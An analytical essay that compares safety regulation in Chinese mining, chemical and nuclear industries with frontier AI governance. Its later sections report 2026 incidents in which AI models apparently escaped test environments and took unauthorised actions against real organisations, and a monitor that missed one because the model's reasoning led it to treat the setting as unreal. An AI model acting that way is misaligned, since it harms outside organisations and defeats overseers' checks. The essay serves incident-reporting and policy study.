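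In an earlier study, *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections* (2015), Fisman and Wang found that workers at politically connected companies died at two to three times the rate of workers elsewhere. The gap was smaller in provinces where local officials' promotions depended on safety. This suggests that tying promotions to safety made some officials less willing to tolerate dangerous conditions, although it also gave them more reason to hide deaths.

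### The hidden coal faces at Liushenyu

Improvement then slowed. In February 2023 an open-pit mine in Inner Mongolia collapsed and killed 53 people. According to an official commentary on the safety measures that followed, the causes were high coal prices, the pursuit of profit and mines working beyond their capacity to keep up supplies. The government itself had demanded that mines keep up supplies after power cuts in 2021. Nationally, deaths in all kinds of mining fell by 6.1% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China reports fewer coal mining accidents, fatalities in 2025* (2025).

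On 22 May 2026 gas exploded in the Liushenyu coal mine in Shanxi and killed 82 miners, the worst toll in more than a decade. Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Weak safety may have led to mine blast*, write that the operator allegedly kept two sets of maps and two monitoring systems, one for regulators and one for actual production. They say it sealed unrecorded working areas behind false doors and sprayed concrete before inspections, then reopened them. Of the 247 people underground, 103 carried no locator card, and the rescuers' maps did not match the tunnels.

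The hidden areas were dangerous as well as illegal. Coal seams release methane, which can explode once it makes up about 5% of the air, so ventilation limits how much coal crews can safely dig in a gassy mine. Coal dug at an unrecorded face is not counted towards that limit.

Regulators knew of problems at Liushenyu before the explosion. Associated Press' *82 dead in China’s worst coal mine disaster in years* (2026) reports that the national mine safety agency put it on a list of disaster-prone mines in 2024 because of its gas. WSWS (2026), a socialist news site, quotes the state news agency Xinhua as writing that regulators found concealed faces in 2025 and fined the operator, which carried on anyway. Zhang's *In China’s coal country, party chief called to account* (2026) reports that the county's Party chief had inspected the mine a few months before the explosion. A ventilation manager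 at another mine told Yang and Zhu that even one extra face noticeably changes how much electricity, air and water a mine uses, so inspectors could have suspected fraud without going underground.

Ignorance is therefore a poor excuse for the regulators, and corruption may be a better explanation. In January 2026 the Shanxi bureau of the mine safety agency announced that coal mine deaths were 71.4% lower in 2025 than in 2021 (GMT8 Press' *During the "14th Five-Year Plan" period, Shanxi's coal production increased* (2026)). By July the Party's disciplinary commission was investigating the bureau's director (ABC News' *China investigates mine-safety official for corruption after deadly gas explosion* (2026)). Wu (2026), on the state news portal China Net, counted six people from the bureau under investigation. The commission's notice gave no details, so it is not yet clear what the director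 did or whether it involved Liushenyu.

The public response was unlike the Soviet one after Kyshtym. State media reported the explosion within a day, and miners described it on television. Liang (2026), in *Chinese safety official investigated over deadly Liushenyu Coal Mine blast*, reports that 24 central teams began unannounced checks across the country and that the government asked the public for tips about hidden accidents and corrupt regulators. One Shanxi county offered up to 2 million yuan (about $295,000) for information about a hidden coal face, according to Caixin's *Deadly Mine Blast Exposes Hidden Operations in China’s Coal Sector* (2026). The checks reduced output, and national coal production in June was 9.7% lower than a year earlier (Reuters, *China's June coal output falls 9.7% year-on-year after mine accident*, 2026).

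Rewards for informers partly substitute for a free press and independent unions. They may well uncover cheating by owners, but people have less reason to inform on officials who might identify them. On 5 December 2026, state television again reported on masked gas sensors and invented safety reports, this time at mines in Guizhou province.

### Tianjin and the hazards that targets leave out

Yearly death counts will eventually reveal unsafe coal mines, because these tend to have a fatal accident every few years. But a badly run chemical warehouse may cause no deaths until it explodes, so the danger doesn't show in its district's safety record before then.

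On 12 August 2015, such a warehouse exploded at the port of Tianjin, killing 173 people and injuring 798. The official inquiry traced the fire to nitrocellulose, which companies keep damp because it can ignite by itself when dry. It had dried out in the summer heat, much as the waste in the Mayak tank had before it exploded. The fire then reached about 800 tonnes of ammonium nitrate. More than half of the dead were firefighters, many of whom did not know what the warehouse contained.

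The company in Tianjin had handled dangerous goods for months without a valid licence, and blocks of flats stood closer to the site than the rules allowed. One of its main owners, the son of a former police chief at the port, held his shares in another person's name. Courts later convicted 49 people, 25 of them officials. Officials in Tianjin went to prison for letting a dangerous business operate close to homes, unlike officials at Bhopal, who had done the same.

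Setting a target for one hazard may make another worse. In 2014 China revised its environmental law to allow much heavier fines and to judge local officials on pollution. *Dying to Survive* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used news reports from 2008 to 2017 to compare accidents in polluting and cleaner industries before and after the change. Accidents in heavily polluting industries rose by about 60% relative to cleaner ones. Listed companies in polluting industries also cut their safety spending relative to others. These findings are consistent with companies funding pollution controls by spending less on accident prevention.

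Increased news coverage could also explain the rise. The Tianjin explosion happened a few months after the new law took effect, and it probably led journalists to report more accidents at chemical plants. Chen and colleagues got similar results when they looked only at small accidents and when they added official data. These checks make the finding more credible, but neither fully removes the effect of extra attention. The fall in safety spending is harder to explain by news coverage. The timing alone also does not show that the law caused the Tianjin explosion.

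Chen and colleagues report that in 2018 the Chinese government stopped publishing information on industrial accidents. If so, Chinese engineers lost an important way to learn from other people's mistakes.

### Who regulates Chinese reactors?

China's nuclear regulator, the National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), was founded in 1984 and is now part of the Ministry of Ecology and Environment. A separate agency plans the country's energy supply, and state companies build and run the reactors. This arrangement separates inspectors from reactor designers better than the Soviet one did before 1984, and it resembles Japan's present system. But the Communist Party appoints the leaders of both the regulator and the large nuclear companies, and no opposition party or independent court can help the regulator in a dispute.

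The NNSA can license plants, inspect them and order them to stop. The Nuclear Safety Law, in force since 2018, also requires operators to publish information about the safety of their plants. An Atomic Energy Law followed in January 2026, but it covers the industry's development as well as its safety, so it does not by itself make the regulator more independent. Staffing has long been a concern. In early 2011 the research office of China's cabinet warned that the regulator had too few people and recommended placing it directly under the cabinet, which the government did not do.

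Chinese reactors benefited from other countries' experience from the start. China bought French, Canadian, Russian and American designs, nearly all of them cooled and moderated by pressurized water. Its power reactors have containments. The IAEA sent teams to review the regulator in 2010 and 2016. After the Fukushima accident, the government suspended approvals for new reactors for about a year and a half while it inspected existing ones, whereas Soviet leaders made no comparable pause after Three Mile Island.

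The regulator's work is growing quickly. Xinhua's *China's nuclear power sector moves toward smarter, greener development* (2026) reports that China had 59 commercial reactors at the end of 2025 and could build up to 50 at once. By October 2026, 65 had operating licences, and the head of the NNSA expects the number to approach 100 by 2030. Global Times' *China’s environment authority adds nuclear power safety divisions amid industry expansion* (2026) describes two new departments, revealed in civil service recruitment notices, one to supervise construction and the other to supervise operation. Specialist departments should help, but the number of inspectors matters more, and neither report gives it.

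### Five damaged rods at Taishan

The Taishan nuclear plant, about 130 kilometres west of Hong Kong, has two French-designed EPR reactors. A Chinese state company, CGN, owns most of the plant, and the French state power company EDF owns 30%. In 2020 some of the metal tubes around unit 1's fuel began to leak.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | EDF learns of leaking fuel rods |
| 8 June 2021 | Framatome, the EDF subsidiary that designed the reactor, asks the US government for permission to use American technical help |
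| 14 June | CNN reports the request |
| 16 June | the NNSA confirms that about five rods are damaged |
| 22 July | EDF says it would have shut down such a reactor in France |
| 30 July | CGN shuts the reactor down |
| August 2022 | the reactor restarts |

The danger to the public was small. Unit 1 contains more than 60,000 rods, so the five damaged ones were less than 0.01% of the total. According to the NNSA, the plant was designed to cope with damage to 0.25%, or about 150 rods. When a rod leaks, xenon and krypton gas escape into the cooling water but remain inside the reactor's steel vessel and pipes, which stand in a containment building. The plant can collect most of the gas and let it decay before release. Many nuclear plants have run with a few leaking rods.

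CNN reported that Framatome's letter warned of an "imminent radiological threat" and accused the Chinese regulator, the NNSA, of raising the limits for radiation outside the plant to avoid a shutdown. Framatome had a reason to use strong language, because the United States had restricted exports to CGN in 2019 and would grant an exception more readily in an emergency. The NNSA denied raising any limit outside the plant and said it had approved a limit on the gas in the cooling water. Both sides may have been describing the same decision, since that limit helps to control how much gas can eventually reach the outside. If so, the NNSA's denial was accurate but did not answer the main criticism, that it had let a reactor with worsening fuel continue to run.

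EDF's statement in July is the best evidence that CGN and the regulator waited too long. EDF called the situation serious but not an emergency, and said that in France it would have stopped the reactor to examine the fuel and prevent further damage. It had little reason to exaggerate the problem, because it was building the same design in France and Britain and, as a part-owner, lost money when the reactor stopped. The plant's province, Guangdong, was short of electricity that summer. That may explain why CGN was reluctant to stop a 1,660-megawatt reactor, although neither CGN nor the regulator gave this as a reason.

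The public waited about eight months to learn of the damage, which an American broadcaster first reported. The French utility EDF had also kept quiet. The Chinese regulator published the number of damaged rods within two days of the report, so it is hard to see what it had gained by waiting. The delay could have mattered more in a worse case. If a plant's neighbours learn about a harmless fault only from abroad, they have less reason to believe the next official reassurance.

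### How Chinese incentives differ from Soviet ones

Soviet plant managers earned bonuses for output, and ministries faced little penalty for accidents that nobody heard about. Chinese leaders, who depend on a similarly small group of supporters, tied some of their subordinates' careers to safety. This is a serious problem for selectorate theory in its simplest form, because miners are not part of the winning coalition. A defender of the theory could reply that large disasters threaten autocrats through unrest, and that mobile phones have made such disasters much harder to hide than in 1957. China had also become many times richer, so its leaders sacrificed less growth for safer mines than earlier governments would have.

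Chinese officials still have to balance safety against growth and electricity supply, and the accidents of 2023 and 2026 suggest that mines neglect safety when demand for coal is high. The system works best where Beijing regularly receives figures and can compare provinces.

Taishan also differed from the RBMK in its ties to foreign business. The Soviet Union designed the RBMK alone and did not sell it abroad. CGN's French partner had access to Taishan's data, and CGN hoped to export reactors, so it would have lost customers after a bad accident. That gave Chinese managers a commercial reason for caution that the RBMK's designers lacked. The advantage may shrink as China builds more reactors of its own design with its own equipment.

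None of this shows how well China would prevent a severe reactor accident. Its plants had run for roughly 700 reactor-years by the end of 2025 without one. Even at a dangerous rate of one accident per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of no accident in that time would be about 50%. Chinese leaders could judge their coal mine policies by thousands of deaths a year, but the country's reactors have so far produced almost no comparable data.

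## What the record suggests for frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models, built by a small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China. Their accident record is even shorter than that of China's reactors. In July and August 2026, three American companies and a British government institute disclosed that AI models had acted against real outside organisations during security tests. The known damage was small, but in older industries events this small sometimes turned out to be precursors to larger accidents.

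### Who compares AI with reactors and rockets

Researchers had begun borrowing ideas from those industries before the incidents. The 2025 review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* finds that writers on domestic regulation draw on nuclear power for ideas about risk management, liability and incident investigation, and that they are quite optimistic about the results. One borrowed idea is "affirmative safety", under which a developer must show that certain risks stay below a preset limit. Thiokol's engineers faced the opposite demand on the night before the Challenger launch, when they had to prove that the boosters were not ready.

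*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines. Critics such as Kapoor object that nuclear weapons involve central control, clear physical constraints and discrete catastrophes, none of which applies to AI. *Catastrophic Liability* replies that it compares AI with civilian power stations, not weapons. This answers only part of the objection, because power stations have clear physical constraints too. Engineers could measure how much the chain reaction in a Soviet RBMK reactor sped up as its cooling water boiled, but nobody can make a comparable measurement for an AI model.

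*From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) uses Chernobyl to argue that safety devices added to an unsafe design will eventually fail, so developers should build human values into a model throughout its training. Chernobyl's RBMK reactor supports the claim about added safety devices. But Canada's CANDU reactors have a similar weakness and rely on added shutdown systems, and the containment at Three Mile Island held. The nuclear record therefore favours working on both the design and the barriers.

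*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) applies Diane Vaughan's theory to AI and attributes Three Mile Island to improvised workarounds that had become standard practice. The missed warning from Davis-Besse suggests a simpler failure of communication. AI developers could have either problem, but a company can fix a broken reporting chain much faster than it can change what its staff regard as normal.

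### Who disclosed the 2026 testing incidents, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who disclosed | What they disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | models left an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| 30 July | Anthropic | three incidents affecting three organisations, the earliest in April |
| 4 August | UK AI Security Institute | unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in the institute's own tests |
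| 5 August | Meta | a model entered another company's systems |
| 9 September | Anthropic | a fourth incident, from January |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company began reviewing its own tests on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. It stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, found the three incidents the next day and began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July. Anthropic's review is good evidence that one company's openness can help another find its own faults. By contrast, 18 months passed between the stuck valve at Davis-Besse and the accident at Three Mile Island, and the warning never reached the second plant.

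The companies also shared a supplier. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, reports that Meta's incident happened during testing by Irregular, an outside firm. Irregular had also provided the test environments in Anthropic's cases. A fault at one contractor can therefore affect several developers, and each may see only its own part of the problem.

Anthropic's fourth incident was the earliest, six months before OpenAI's disclosure. The company had the record but had not looked at it. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the relevant ones. A wider search covered about 481 million records, of which software flagged 9.2 million for closer review. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No one has shown that a manager suppressed a warning about the January incident. The NRC had a similar problem with its event reports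 before 1979.

Two of the first three organisations had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its report. Swedish workers detected Chernobyl's fallout on their own, but an AI incident may leave no trace that its victims recognise. In that respect, these incidents are more like the Green Run at Hanford, which outsiders learned about only from the organisation responsible.

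Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because its models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access. In September it withdrew that judgement and attributed the models' behaviour partly to biased reasoning, which disregarded evidence that the systems were real, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. The new explanation was less convenient for Anthropic because it moved some of the blame from the test arrangements to the company's own product. This change took six weeks, whereas INSAG took six years to move much of the blame for Chernobyl from the operators to the reactor.

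Accident rates are as hard to compare in frontier AI as in older industries. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that one of the company's models took unauthorised actions in nine of the British institute's 43 test runs, or 21%. The company's first review found such actions in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But the British testers had deliberately provided internet access, while many of the runs in the company's review may have had no route to the internet. The difference therefore does not show that the institute tested less carefully or that the company's tests were safer.

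### What companies must report in Europe, America and China

The European Union has the broadest explicit duty of the three. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents and possible remedies "without undue delay", according to the rule quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission adds that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies more willing to file one. The Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

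It is less clear which incidents count as serious. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but that future incidents may fall outside the rule. OpenAI did inform the AI Office of the Hugging Face incident. A later incident, known as RubyGems, is already in dispute. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on it, although the office knew of it and was in contact with the company. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, adds that the office judged the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic to be insufficient, and that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies.

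California's law, SB 53, has a much higher threshold. It requires reports only where there is physical harm, with a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law*. State officials concluded that the Hugging Face incident did not qualify (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, after eight of California's members of Congress intervened, calling the dangers it addressed "hypothetical". OpenAI had also opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). New York and Illinois have since passed their own laws with reporting duties, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

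China made reporting of AI incidents compulsory before any American state did. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the European Union required it for general-purpose systems. But a Chinese requirement may cover a different danger. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to report illegal content, which includes forbidden political speech. A model that entered another company's computers would more naturally fall under the country's general cybersecurity rules.

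| | Reporting duty | Would it cover the Hugging Face incident? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | serious incidents, with an unclear threshold | yes, according to Herbosch |
| California | incidents that cause physical harm | no, according to the state |
| China | illegal content, with separate rules for cybersecurity | probably only under the cybersecurity rules, if it had happened there |

A reporting threshold based on physical harm leaves out most precursors. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse hurt nobody, and neither did the burnt O-rings on the shuttle flights before Challenger. But a very low threshold would produce more reports than a small agency could read. It is probably better to require reports of near misses and pay specialists to analyse them, as the NRC did after 1979. Even then, somebody must act on the results. The physicists' warning from Ignalina reached the RBMK's designer,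 but he did not change the control rods.

### Auditors who cannot stop a release

On 3 December 2026, six American companies agreed with the White House to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, lists SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Each must also form an internal team to monitor its models. Dates for control standards and board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

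The agreement adds deadlines to an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of it as nonbinding, and Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it has no penalties for missing a deadline. A nuclear regulator can shut a reactor even if its owner objects, whereas these auditors will work for the companies they check. Thiokol was in a similar position when it changed its advice to please NASA, its customer.

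Outside review can still be useful, even before it begins. Anthropic discovered the records that contained its fourth incident while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic agreed to give METR wide access for eight weeks and to let employees share confidential information. But an extension needs both sides' consent, so the company could end the inquiry after eight weeks.

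*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes more rigorous outside assessment of companies' safety and security practices, and cites Perrow's and Vaughan's work on accidents. Auditors would have more influence if someone else could act on their findings. INPO's inspectors have influence because insurers read their reports. Auditors will also need access to discarded results, as the fraud at Hamaoka showed. Even an honest audit of procedures has limits, since procedures can miss problems. Anthropic's own pre-release checks had not revealed that one of its models could behave this badly.

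European officials have stronger powers, because the AI Act lets the Commission have a model withdrawn from the European market. But the 2026 incidents happened during testing, and several involved models that their developers had not released. A regulator whose main power is to keep products off the market would act too late to prevent this kind of accident. It would be like a nuclear agency that could stop a power station from selling electricity but not from running a test like the one at Chernobyl.

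### Release dates and hurried explanations

The evidence that deadlines distort safety decisions is weaker for AI companies than for NASA. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some safety testers from months to days. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work faster, which may be true. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI may have run the tests anyway, but outsiders cannot check them without the published assessments.

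Neither case includes anything like the telephone conference before the Challenger launch. Nobody outside the companies can yet compare models that were tested for a long time with models that were tested briefly. The argument for setting release criteria in advance therefore rests mainly on older cases, such as NASA's lack of a firm temperature limit for the shuttle's seals.

Haste can also spoil an investigation. Anthropic wrote that its wish to disclose the July incidents quickly had limited its first analysis, and that it should have avoided strong claims about what its models believed. Soviet experts presented a mistaken account in Vienna only four months after Chernobyl. Fast disclosure is still better than waiting, provided the first explanation is labelled as preliminary and someone is required to revise it. The White House's four-week deadline may cause similar trouble, because it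 leaves very little time to find a competent and independent auditor.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, which are nearly the same in content, though the American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also reports the dialogue and the channel, so the White House is not the only source for the agreement.

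The texts leave out details that matter. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The international convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which governments adopted five months after Chernobyl, is much more specific. It applies when an accident may spread radioactive material to another country in amounts that matter for safety, and it lists what the government must report, including the time, place and nature of the accident.

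A government or company may hesitate to describe an AI failure because doing so would show a rival what its models can do. Hanford's managers kept quiet about contaminated fish for a similar reason. The two governments could start by sharing information that reveals little, such as the discovery that a test environment had an unexpected route to the internet. That information would have been useful to other developers in January 2026, and no one would have had to share a model to provide it.

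### Where the comparison with older industries fails

Engineers could explain the Chernobyl explosion with established physics once they had the data. Anthropic, by contrast, examined its training data and could not find a single root cause for its model's biased reasoning. If developers do not know why a failure occurred, they cannot be sure that a change has fixed it, and regulators cannot easily write a rule against it.

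Unlike the investigators of Chernobyl, AI investigators can safely rerun an incident under different conditions. Anthropic restarted its models from points in the recorded runs and changed the evidence they saw. In a simulated version of one incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. But the newer models had correctly described their surroundings as simulated, so the lower figure may not predict what they would do in a real system.

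The shortage of past accidents also differs between nuclear power and AI. A country needs thousands of reactor-years to learn much about its rate of core melts, but a popular AI model may do millions of tasks a day. If a harmful action occurred once in 10 million tasks and customers started 50 million tasks a day, it would happen about five times a day. Developers can therefore measure common small failures quickly. But they have no record of the catastrophes that worry them most, and they may learn little about that risk from a low rate of small failures.

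Copies of the same software share the same faults. In one of Anthropic's incidents, four separate runs of a model attacked the same real company. Fukushima's backup generators also shared a weakness. An AI system that monitors another may share its weaknesses too. One of Anthropic's new monitors would have missed Anthropic's most worrying incident, the company found, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the surroundings as not real. Once outsiders have a copy of a model, its developer cannot recall or repair that copy the way Soviet engineers repaired the remaining RBMKs.

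AI developers' incentives also differ from those of nuclear operators. Private companies build most frontier models in both the United States and China, and they compete for customers and investors. American power companies shared their failures through INPO partly because they served separate territories. An AI company that discloses a fault may lose business to a rival that keeps quiet, and the people harmed may live in a third country whose government regulates neither company. OpenAI's request for a stronger law makes commercial sense because a reporting duty would bind its competitors too.

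### Does regime type predict safety effort?

The evidence that democracy has an effect is mostly about openness. The known disclosures of summer 2026 came from American companies and a British public body, which published an account of its own test going wrong. Journalists then asked which laws applied, and a watchdog group compared a company's promises with its publications. Soviet engineers who knew about the RBMK's faults did not have to answer to outside journalists or watchdog groups.

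But this evidence has the same reporting bias as the wider accident record. American companies had built the most capable models and ran many demanding tests on them, so they had more incidents to disclose. A Chinese company that reported no incident may have had none, hidden one, or never searched its records.

The pattern is partly reversed for legal duties. China and the European Union required incident reports before any American state did, and the American federal accord of 2026 is voluntary. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many AI services to the public. Much of that assessment concerns political content and protects the Party more than the public, but it lets the state delay releases, a power American officials mostly lack. Although elected leaders govern both the European Union and the United States, their rules differ from each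 other about as much as they differ from China's.

Companies within one country also differ widely. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, graded eight developers on safety. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored highest, but Meta and xAI, also American, did about as badly as the Chinese companies. The grades depend partly on what companies publish, so they may understate precautions that a company keeps private. If the grades are roughly right, the company that built a model is a better guide to how carefully it was developed than the government that company answers to.
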